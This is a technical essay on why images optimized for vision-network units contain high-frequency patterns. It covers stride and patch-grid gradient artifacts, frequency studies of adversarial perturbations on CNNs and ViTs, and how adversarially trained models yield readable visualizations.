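A convolutional classifier has to reduce a large image to a small grid of activations. It can do this by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). The gradient travels back to the image through the same connections, and some pixels have more of them than their neighbours.

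Take a row of pixels and a filter with three weights and a stride of 2, so that each output is

$$y_j=k_0x_{2j}+k_1x_{2j+1}+k_2x_{2j+2}.$$

If the unit's response is the sum of these outputs, then away from the borders

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}=\begin{cases}k_0+k_2 & \text{if } i \text{ is even,}\\ k_1 & \text{if } i \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

With all three weights equal to one, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions these factors multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same pattern for transposed convolution, which image generators use to enlarge images. The backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, so *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) predicts checkerboards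 in the gradients of image classifiers.

The overlap is even when the stride divides the filter size, but the gradient can still be uneven because the weights differ. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2-by-2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, the filter covers every pixel of a 16-by-16 image exactly once, but the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each block of four and 1 at the others. In the extreme case, a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of 2 covers only one position in four, so the other three get no gradient through it. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters.

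Networks usually shrink the image several times, and each step can add a pattern at its own scale. A stride of 2 in the first layer leaves a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, and a second stride of 2 in a later layer leaves one that repeats every 4.

Max pooling shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held this value. That position depends on the image, so the resulting noise is less regular than a checkerboard. Average pooling instead shares the gradient equally among all positions in the window.

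Randomly shifting the image during optimization weakens these patterns. Odena and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, a form of activation maximization that excites a whole layer at once. The artifacts were severe when they kept the image in one position and milder when they moved it at every step. The checkerboard is fixed to the network's grid, so a pixel that gets a large gradient in one position gets a small one after a shift, and the differences partly cancel over many steps.

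### The patch grid of a vision transformer

A plain ViT has no pooling between its blocks, but its patch embedding is a strided convolution, with 16-by-16 filters and a stride of 16 in the case of ViT-B/16. Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the overlap is even. If $E$ is the embedding matrix and $\delta_p$ is the gradient that reaches the vector of patch $p$, the gradient for the pixels of that patch is

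$$\nabla_{x_p}a=E^\top\delta_p.$$

Every patch uses the same $E$. If some pixel positions have small weights in $E$, they get small gradients in every patch, and the pattern repeats every 16 pixels. The formula doesn't force gradients to match across patch borders, so seams can appear.

Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, found such a grid. They summed the input gradients of many publicly available models over 1,000 ordinary images and, separately, over 1,000 random-noise images. The sums for ViTs showed a regular patch pattern in both cases, and pixels at the centre of a patch were more sensitive than pixels at its edge. They also saw patch outlines in their adversarial examples and suggested that gradient ascent gradually produces them.

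Noise images gave the same grid as ordinary ones, so the content of the images did not cause it, though training may have. In an untrained embedding with independent random weights of equal variance, every pixel position has the same expected strength, so patches should not be more sensitive at the centre. The grid's shape within a patch is therefore probably learned, although the architecture fixes its period.

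Adversarial attacks also show the effect of the patch grid. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) tested an attack that could fill a small square of a photograph with any pattern. For a standard DeiT-S, a small ViT, a square that exactly covered one patch increased the loss much more than a same-sized square centred on the corner where four patches meet.

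*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a source of error separate from the strides of convolutional networks, and reduces this error by averaging a model's predictions over shifts of the grid. Random shifts during activation maximization should have a similar effect. If they cover a whole patch evenly, all pixels fall at the centre of a patch equally often. The shifts in the 2017 recipe can exceed the width of a patch, so they should cancel much of the grid pattern.

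This evidence comes from gradients, attacks and predictions, and none of it measures how much of the grid remains in an optimized image. The image's spectrum could help measure this, because a pattern that repeats exactly every 16 pixels across a 224-pixel image consists only of waves that repeat 14, 28, 42 times and so on. A broad excess at high frequencies would need a further cause, such as fine textures that vary from patch to patch.

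### Artifacts or learned features

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand why high-frequency patterns form. They thought strides and pooling were an important part of the cause, and that the patterns were also closely related to adversarial examples.

The word "artifact" can mislead here. A checkerboard in the gradient is not a calculation error: the pixels with large gradients really do influence the unit more. For a small step along the gradient $g$, Parseval's theorem gives

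$$a(x+\eta g)-a(x)\approx\eta\lVert g\rVert^2=\frac{\eta}{WH}\sum_{u,v}\big|\mathcal{F}(g)(u,v)\big|^2.$$

Each frequency raises the response in proportion to its energy in the gradient, whether that energy comes from the stride of a layer or from something the network learned. Researchers disagree about whether the sensitivity to high frequencies comes from the architecture or from the training photographs.

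Several experiments could separate the two:

| Experiment | If the architecture is responsible | If learned features are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize images on an untrained network | The excess is already there | The excess appears only with training |
| Train ViTs with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels | Peaks in the spectrum move, from multiples of 28 cycles per image to multiples of 14 and 7 | Peaks need not follow the patch size |
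| Train the same architecture on photographs without high frequencies | The excess remains | The excess shrinks |
| Show the image to a network that shrinks images differently | The pattern has little effect | The pattern still excites the matching class |

No single row is decisive. Changing the patch size, for example, may also change which features a network can learn.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, ran the first experiment on a convolutional network, though they measured gradients on photographs instead of optimized images. They averaged the Fourier magnitudes of each gradient over all waves of equal frequency and fitted a line to the result. A slope near zero means a lot of high-frequency content. As they followed the gradient through the layers of a ResNet50, the slope jumped at each max-pooling operation, and an untrained ResNet50 showed a similar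 trend. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency content. VGG16 gave similar results. This suggests that much of the high-frequency content in the gradients of convolutional networks does not depend on training.

They also concluded that this content is uninformative, because removing it barely worsened the gradient's prediction of how the output responds to a change in the image. That conclusion does not apply to activation maximization. A frequency affects this prediction only to the extent that the chosen change contains it. Gradient ascent changes the image along the gradient itself, so the change includes whatever high frequencies the gradient contains.

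Pooling is also a doubtful explanation for the unreadable images. VGG16's gradients contain pooling noise, but Fel and colleagues saw no high-frequency excess in VGG's optimized images, apparently because the Fourier weights and augmentations were enough to control the noise. A plain ViT has no max pooling, and its images still had the excess. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering high frequencies out of the gradient improved explanations of a ViT less than those of convolutional networks, and they suspected that something different happens in transformers.

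Odena and colleagues came closer to showing that gradient artifacts can end up in images. They studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network learns to make images by following gradients from a discriminator network. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong patterns that repeated every 2 pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the patterns were very mild. Images from untrained generators also had checkerboards, but those came from the generators' own enlarging layers, so they are weaker evidence about classifiers.

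Artifacts may transfer between networks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* reports on images reconstructed by gradient descent from the activations of a network with strided convolutions. The reconstructions scored better when the network used to judge them also had strided convolutions. This matters when testing the prediction that an unreadable image should excite other models trained on similar data. If both models have the same strides, the image might transfer because of their shared design, so a second network that downsamples differently would make a fairer test.

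Some high-frequency content is learned. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and a smooth area on the other. An accurate image of what such a unit detects has to contain high frequencies. But a checkerboard caused by a stride also makes the unit respond more strongly, so the optimized image alone can't show which of its fine patterns the unit learned to detect.

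The two causes can also reinforce each other during training. Training adjusts filters with gradients that pass through the same strided layers, so checkerboards affect the filters that a network learns, as *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* notes. Odena and colleagues speculated that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, since a small change to a few influential pixels could have a large effect, but they did not investigate this. If they are right, some fine patterns come from the architecture and are also useful to an attacker.

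Nobody seems to have published the two most direct tests for vision transformers, which are optimizing images on an untrained ViT and comparing the spectra of ViTs that differ only in patch size. FlexiViT, a ViT trained to work with several patch sizes, would be convenient for the second test, and Fel and colleagues already used it for other measurements. Without such tests, the high-frequency excess they found in 2023 is only weak evidence for non-robust features.

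### Readable images without a fixed magnitude

Some units of a ViT produce readable images even when the search is free to choose the magnitudes. Ghiasi and colleagues showed this in 2022. For entry $i$ of a layer's vectors, written $h_{i,p}$ for patch $p$, their objective amounts to

$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big[\sum_p h_{i,p}\big(\tau_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\tau_k(x)\big)\Big],$$

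where the $\tau_k$ are eight random augmentations, drawn afresh at each of 400 steps.

$\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A wave that repeats 100 times across a 224-pixel image has about 70 times the total variation of a wave of the same amplitude that repeats once. The penalty therefore discourages high frequencies without excluding any. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) still uses it when synthesizing images that a ViT assigns to a chosen class.

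Each augmentation combines three changes. The program shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, which is two patch widths on ViT-B/16. It randomly rescales and offsets each colour channel, a step called ColorShift. It also adds random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to zero during the search. Ghiasi and colleagues call this last step Gaussian smoothing. It averages the unit's response over many nearby images rather than blurring the image, so patterns that raise the response only for one exact set of pixel values lose their advantage.

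On ViT-B/16, this method failed for the keys, queries and values in both early and deep layers, and high-frequency patterns dominated the images. The feed-forward layers produced readable images, which progressed from edges and textures in the early blocks to whole objects in the later ones.

The optimized image for one unit in the fifth layer looked like gravel. The validation photograph that activated this unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit responded to the gravel, not the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models, including the vision transformer variants DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins. They compared the optimized images with such photographs by eye and did not report spectra or legibility scores, so it is unclear how much high-frequency energy the readable images contain.

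Activation maximization failed for keys but not for feed-forward units, which complicates the hypothesis about non-robust features. Gradients for both reach the image through the same patch embedding, and Ghiasi and colleagues used the same penalty and augmentations for both. If the patch grid or a general sensitivity to fine patterns had caused the failure, the feed-forward units should have failed too.

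This does not rule out the hypothesis, because units in the same network may give different weights to fine patterns. In the linear example with 10,000 weak coordinates, cutting each weak weight to a tenth was enough to bring the visible coordinate back. A mild penalty might therefore work for a feed-forward unit but not for a key. But this version of the hypothesis requires keys, queries and values to be more sensitive to small perturbations than feed-forward units are, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not measure that.

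Their own explanation is superposition in the narrower layers, which have 768 entries per patch instead of 3,072. They also tried the 768-entry vectors that enter the attention layers. The resulting images were roughly meaningful in early layers and much harder to interpret in deep ones, which fits the explanation if deeper layers hold more concepts.

However, the layers differ in more than width. A query $q$ and a key $k$ affect the network only through their dot product, and for any rotation $R$,

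$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q\cdot k.$$

Rotating all the queries and keys of an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) would therefore leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so training is unlikely to give a single entry of a key its own meaning. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized the feed-forward layer after its nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately. A rotation there would change what the network computes, so single entries can take on separate meanings. A test of width alone would compare feed-forward layers of different sizes.

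Non-robust features would explain more directly why the failed images are full of high frequencies. Superposition and rotation don't explain this. We might expect a unit that responds to both dogs and cars, for example, to produce a jumble of dogs and cars without noise.

Superposition is also harder to apply to the images that Fel and colleagues measured. They optimized class logits, and each logit has one intended meaning, even if many concepts share the layer beneath it. Non-robust features are a less convincing explanation for ViTs, because Ghiasi and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from photographs reduced the accuracy of ViTs much less than that of ResNets.

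## Whether non-robust features are high-frequency features

If removing high frequencies from photographs harms ViTs less than ResNets, it is odd that a ViT's optimized images contain so much high-frequency energy. The hypothesis about non-robust features combines fragility under small perturbations with high spatial frequency, but the two may not occur together. The definition of a non-robust feature does not involve frequency, so only experiments can show whether fragile features are usually high-frequency.

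One reason to expect some overlap between non-robust and high-frequency features is that the high-frequency components of photographs are much weaker than the low-frequency ones, but an attacker can add either at the same strength. A perturbation too weak to change a low-frequency component much can therefore cancel or reverse a high-frequency one. However, a faint low-frequency pattern, such as a slight tint across the whole picture, would be just as easy to reverse.

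### Filtering photographs by frequency

The simplest experiment takes the Fourier transform of a photograph, removes every frequency outside a chosen band and transforms the result back into an image. Testing an existing network on the filtered photographs measures how much it relies on the removed frequencies, while training a new network on them measures how well the remaining frequencies predict the label.

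Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested convolutional networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30 percent when only low frequencies remained and the photographs looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50 percent when only high frequencies remained, although these were so faint that Yin and colleagues had to amplify them to show them in print. High frequencies that people barely see can therefore be useful for classification.

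Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 photographs into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight photographs for which a ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly, even though the high-frequency part was nearly invisible and the low-frequency part looked almost the same as the original. They selected these eight, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

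Other results from Wang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Yin and colleagues. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on the low-frequency part of photographs reached 75.2 percent accuracy on unfiltered test photographs, while those trained on the high-frequency part reached 10.0 percent, no better than guessing. But Yin and colleagues filtered their test photographs in the same way as their training ones. Unfiltered photographs contain strong low frequencies that were absent from the high-frequency training images. This mismatch may explain the low accuracy, which therefore does not show that high frequencies are useless.

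How much models rely on different frequencies also varies between datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) randomly dropped 90 percent of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training. Accuracy fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10, 10 percent on TinyImageNet and 35 percent on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

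### Adding single waves

A network can be sensitive to a wave that it does not need. To map sensitivity, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to ordinary photographs:

$$\tilde x = x \pm v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of norm one, $v$ is its strength and the program picks the sign at random. Plotting the error rate for every wave gives a Fourier heat map. Standard models made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

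The ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, whose waves repeat at most 31 times in either direction. The finest waves on a 224-pixel image repeat 112 times, so most of the sensitivity the map shows is at low or middle frequencies. The added waves were also fairly strong: at a norm of 15.7, they changed a typical pixel value by at least 4 percent of the brightness range. The map therefore measures average sensitivity to visible waves, while an attack searches for the worst combination of much weaker ones.

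For very small changes, the gradient gives the whole map at once, because

$$a(x+vU)-a(x)\approx v\,\langle\nabla_x a(x),U\rangle,$$

and the inner product is the gradient's component along that wave. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, define sensitivity in this way. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, and that these depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This measure is closer to activation maximization than a heat map is, since the search follows the same kind of gradient.

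### The spectra of attacks

Researchers can also run an attack without restricting its frequencies and then measure which ones it uses. Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, subtracted each original photograph from its perturbed copy and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the differences. For a standard model, the perturbations were spread about evenly over the frequencies and contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They also explained that JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, had failed as a defence because an attacker can find errors at the frequencies that remain.

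The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes evidence that successful universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many photographs, are mostly high-frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) points out that low-frequency attacks also succeed, which conflicts with such findings, and that attacking both ranges together can work even better.

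Maiya and colleagues attribute the conflict to the datasets. They measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affected a ResNet-18's highest logit. The most influential frequencies were high for CIFAR-10 but low to middling for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The pattern was the same for VGG-16, for $\ell_2$ attacks and after they shrank the larger photographs. They also found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets, which is direct evidence that imperceptible perturbations need not be high-frequency.

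Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a "low" frequency. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so it can't contain a wave that repeats more than 16 times across its width. Maiya and colleagues sort frequencies into the 64 of an 8-by-8 cosine transform, like the one in JPEG. The lowest nonzero frequency in such a block has a period of 16 pixels, so it would repeat 14 times across a 224-pixel image. A wave with three times that frequency would repeat 42 times. Some patterns that they count as low or middle frequency would therefore look fairly fine in an optimized image.

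The attack also affects the spectrum. An $\ell_\infty$ attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. A square wave also contains waves at three, five and seven times the original frequency, with a third, a fifth and a seventh of its amplitude. The spectra of such attacks therefore contain high frequencies that were not in the gradient.

### Attacks confined to one band

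In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how useful and how fragile the features in each frequency band of ImageNet photographs are. To test usefulness, they trained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on one band at a time. To test fragility, they attacked a standard MobileNetV1 on full photographs, setting the gradient to zero outside the chosen band before each step. The standard model was about 73 percent accurate without an attack.

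| Band (repeats across the image) | New network trained and tested on this band | Standard model shown only this band | Standard model on full photographs attacked in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 58.6% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| 15 to 30 | 59.3% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 45 to 60 | 59.5% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 75 to 90 | 57.6% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 105 to 120 | 52.8% | 0.1% | 6.8% |

Every band predicts the label about equally well, and attacks in every band greatly reduce accuracy. For every network trained on a single band, an attack within that band reduced accuracy to 0.3 percent or less. These results suggest that ImageNet photographs contain useful, non-robust features at nearly all frequencies.

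The lowest band contains only about 700 waves, while the band from 75 to 90 contains about 7,800. An attacker therefore has far fewer directions to work with in the lowest band, so these results are not evidence that low frequencies are safer. However, these attacks take the sign of the filtered gradient, which leaks some energy into other bands. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack without the sign step, and tested how well a network could still classify the attacked photographs from their low frequencies alone. Low-frequency features withstood both kinds of attack better than high-frequency ones. High-frequency features therefore seem more fragile on average, although fragile features exist in every band.

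Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing the filters in the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 as a defence. They mixed each weight with its neighbours, which weakens the network's response to high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3 to 8.6 percent, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. Adversarial training gave 40.3 percent under the same attack. If fragility came only from high frequencies, smoothing should have helped much more, although Wang and colleagues did not retrain the network afterwards.

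### Vision transformers

All these results come from convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compared them with ViTs by running an ordinary attack and keeping only the perturbation's high or low frequencies. They report that ViTs learn fewer high-frequency patterns and are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations. Adding convolutional layers to a ViT improved its accuracy on ordinary photographs but made it less robust. They used public models trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

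In 2024 Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that the usual attacks favour transformers because they mostly add high frequencies. They cite Park and Kim's *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) for the claim that transformers rely more on low-frequency features. Their own attack can change the magnitudes $r$, the phases $\varphi$ or the pixels:

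$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\,e^{i(\varphi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big)+\delta_{\text{pixel}}.$$

The program chooses one of the three perturbations to increase the classification loss while keeping $x'$ close to $x$. Pixel changes worked best against two ResNets trained on ImageNet, while phase changes worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The phase attack mostly distorted high frequencies for ResNet50 and low frequencies for the transformers. When Kim and colleagues restricted it to a high-frequency band, it was more effective against ResNet50 but much less effective against ViT-B.

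The phase attack has a built-in limit that matters here. Changing the phase of a wave by $\delta$ alters the image by

$$\big|r e^{i(\varphi+\delta)}-r e^{i\varphi}\big|=2r\,|\sin(\delta/2)|\le 2r,$$

so it can never change a wave by more than twice its strength in the photograph. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so this attack cannot add much high-frequency energy to any network's input. ResNet50 and ViT-B faced the same limit, so the difference between them is still informative. But ViT-B's resistance to phase changes at high frequencies does not show that it would resist strong fine waves, which a search from noise is free to add.

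More recent work also finds that attacks on transformers act at lower frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from adversarial CIFAR-10 images and gradually restored them. With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks classified adversarial and ordinary images about equally well. As more frequencies returned, their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40 percent, then fell to zero once the middle and high frequencies were restored. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy on adversarial and ordinary images differed by 10 to 20 percentage points from the start, and accuracy on adversarial images began to fall at low and middle frequencies.

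Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with three other attacks. But all three datasets consist of small photographs. A 32-pixel photograph enlarged to 224 pixels for a ViT contains detail that repeats at most about 16 times across the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about how ViTs respond to the much finer waves that a 224-pixel optimized image can contain.

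Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, retrained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs with either blur or random noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 64.9 to 75.3 percent but made almost no difference on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur. Blur removes high frequencies, and Yin and colleagues count it among the corruptions that mainly affect them, although Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one. The experiment used random corruptions instead of perturbations chosen to raise the loss, so it is not adversarial training in the usual sense and provides little evidence about where a ViT's non-robust features lie.

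### Reliance and sensitivity

The evidence on ViTs seems to conflict with their optimized images, but much of it concerns reliance, while gradient ascent depends on sensitivity. A linear unit shows how far apart the two can be. Let $w_f$ be the unit's weight on a wave and $s_f$ the typical strength of that wave in photographs. If the waves vary independently, the shares of a band $B$ are

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\sum_{f\in B}w_f^2s_f^2}{\sum_f w_f^2s_f^2},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_{f\in B}w_f^2}{\sum_f w_f^2}.$$

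A unit's reliance on a frequency band is the share of the variation in its response to photographs that the band accounts for. Its sensitivity to the band is the share of its gradient's energy that lies in the band, which does not depend on how strong those frequencies are in natural images.

Suppose the unit gives equal weight to every wave that repeats between 1 and 112 times, and that photographs follow the $1/f^2$ law. The waves that repeat more than 56 times then account for about 15 percent of the unit's variation on photographs but 75 percent of its gradient energy. If the unit's weights on those fine waves were only a third as large, they would account for about 2 percent of the variation, so filtering them out would hardly matter. They would still account for 25 percent of the gradient energy, which is more than their 15 percent share of the energy in a photograph.

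A ViT could therefore ignore most of the fine detail in photographs and still have a gradient with more high-frequency energy than photographs have. The experiments of Shao and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they changed the perturbation rather than the photograph and so measured sensitivity. They found that ViTs are less sensitive to high frequencies than convolutional networks are, but a ViT could still be sensitive enough for a search to use those frequencies.

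Zhang and colleagues found that a network can even be sensitive to waves that were absent from its training data. They trained a MobileNetV1 on photographs that contained only waves repeating 25 times or fewer. It was 66.5 percent accurate on such photographs, but an attack meant to use only the missing higher frequencies cut this to 0.3 percent. The attack's sign step may have introduced some lower frequencies, so the result probably overstates the network's sensitivity to the higher ones.

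A linear unit shows how this could happen. Each training update changes its weights in proportion to the input, so the weight on a wave that never appears in the input keeps its random starting value unless some other rule, such as weight decay, shrinks it. In a convolutional network, however, the nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter determine its response at every frequency, so learning to use low frequencies also changes its response to high ones.

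Sensitivity to a wave that never appeared in training does not come from a non-robust feature, because the wave never predicted a label there. It would be a bug in Nakkiran's sense. Ordinary photographs contain only weak high frequencies, so some of a ViT's response to strong fine waves could also be left over from its random starting weights or be a side effect of what it learned at lower frequencies. High-frequency energy in an optimized image would then not be evidence of useful features in the data.

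### From a small attack to a long search

The distinction between reliance and sensitivity does not fully explain the ViT images that Fel and colleagues measured in 2023. Their search used the Fourier parametrization, whose weights are meant to suppress high frequencies. With weights of $1/f$ and plain gradient ascent, the linear unit with equal sensitivity to all waves would produce an image with only about 0.02 percent of its energy in waves that repeat more than 56 times, so sensitivity alone would not give the image too much high-frequency energy.

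The optimizer may explain part of the difference. The 2017 recipe uses Adam, which moves every Fourier coefficient about equally far as long as the sign of its gradient stays the same. A ViT's low sensitivity to high-frequency waves would therefore do little to slow their growth. In the linear example, Adam raises their share of the energy from 0.02 percent to about 15 percent, the same as in photographs. For their share to exceed that in photographs, the low-frequency gradients would still have to change sign more often than the high-frequency ones.

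That could happen in a long search from noise, which has to build the broad shapes that an attack's starting photograph already contains. Once the search has found a broad shape that suits the unit, changing that shape further may not raise the unit's response, but adding high-frequency patterns still may.

Some evidence from photographs fits this idea. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on six neighbouring ImageNet classes, including several kinds of spider. With only low frequencies present, MobileNetV3-Large and the transformer Swin-T assigned all the examples to one of these classes. As high frequencies returned, the networks' predictions moved towards the correct class. The classes seem to share their low-frequency features, so a network must use finer detail to tell them apart. Activation maximization for one kind of spider might likewise produce a general spider shape early and then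 continue to add detail. However, Fel and colleagues averaged images for all 1,000 classes, many of which have no close neighbours.

A direct test would be to run the same search on one ViT with Adam and with plain gradient ascent, and record how often the gradient at each frequency changes sign. If the high-frequency excess disappeared without Adam, the optimizer would be largely responsible for it. If it remained, the ViT's high-frequency gradients would have to be much stronger on images far from photographs than the experiments on photographs suggest.

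## Optimizing images on adversarially trained models

If non-robust features make optimized images unreadable, the same optimization should produce readable images on a model that has learned not to use those features. Adversarial training is the usual way to get such a model. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT compared robust and standard ResNets in this way and found that the robust models' images were readable. It is less clear what this result shows about standard models, because adversarial training changes much more about a model than its optimized images.

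### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on photographs small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximization, which no program can solve exactly for a deep network. For each batch of photographs, the training program holds the weights fixed, starts from a small random perturbation, and adjusts it over several steps to increase the loss. It then updates the weights using the perturbed photographs and their correct labels, and uses the new weights to compute the next perturbations.

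It is not obvious that such an update reduces the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem. If $\delta^\star$ is the single worst perturbation, then

$$\nabla_\theta\max_\delta L_\theta(x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\delta^\star,y),$$

so the program can treat the perturbed photograph as an ordinary training image. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and a true maximum, and projected gradient descent finds only an approximate one. In their experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

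In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm up to 3, using seven attack steps of size 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of norm 3 changes a typical value by about 2/255, less than 1 percent of the brightness range. With seven attack steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

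### Input gradients and long attacks

The first evidence came from single gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained ResNet-50s on Restricted ImageNet, with either an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 or an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of a test photograph. The plot looked like noise for a standard model but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for the robust models, even though they had only rescaled the values and clipped the extreme ones.

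Because a gradient shows only one step and activation maximization takes hundreds, Tsipras and colleagues also ran long attacks. Each attack changed a test photograph to increase the loss, staying within an $\ell_2$ distance of 40, forty times the limit used in training. On a robust model, the photograph gradually took on the features of another class, and people could often mistake the result for a member of that class. On a standard model, it became a noisy version of the original, even though the same distance limit allowed large visible changes. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory.

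Adversarial training is not the only way to get this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by averaging its output over random noise:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+n)\big].$$

Ghiasi and colleagues approximated the same kind of average by adding noise to the image at each optimization step on a ViT. They used a standard model without changing it, so some of the benefit of robustness may be available without retraining.

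### Inverting representations and visualizing single units

Engstrom and colleagues worked with the activations of the penultimate layer, which they call the representation. They first ran the same kind of inversion that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild images. They took 10,000 steps of size 1 and set an $\ell_2$ limit of 1,000. The limit had no effect, since even an all-black and an all-white image are only 388 apart.

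As in that earlier work, the robust model's results resembled the target image, but the standard model's did not. The robust model could also invert images from classes outside its training set, and even structured random patterns.

Next they limited how far the image could move. The standard model's representation came close to the target's when the image had barely changed, but the robust model's did so only when the limit was much larger than the distance of 3 used in adversarial training. Adversarial training directly constrains the model only within that distance of the training photographs, but its effects extend much further. This matters for activation maximization, which takes most of its steps far from any photograph.

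Engstrom and colleagues maximized one unit, or entry, of the representation at a time, using 200 steps of size 1 and no Fourier weights, augmentations or smoothness penalty. On the robust model, maximizing a given unit produced the same recognizable concept from different starting images, including noise. On the standard model, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. For two randomly chosen units of the robust model, the concept in the optimized image also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

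They could also add a concept to a photograph by stopping the search early, once the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer. They added stripes to some photographs this way and "red limbs" to others.

Engstrom and colleagues then applied random shifts and rotations while optimizing images on a standard VGG16, which they considered the best modern architecture for visualization. The images improved but remained much harder to recognize than those from the robust ResNet-50, which were made without any such help. Part of this difference may come from the choice of layer. Olah and colleagues had already remarked that neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer before the classifier did not seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas.

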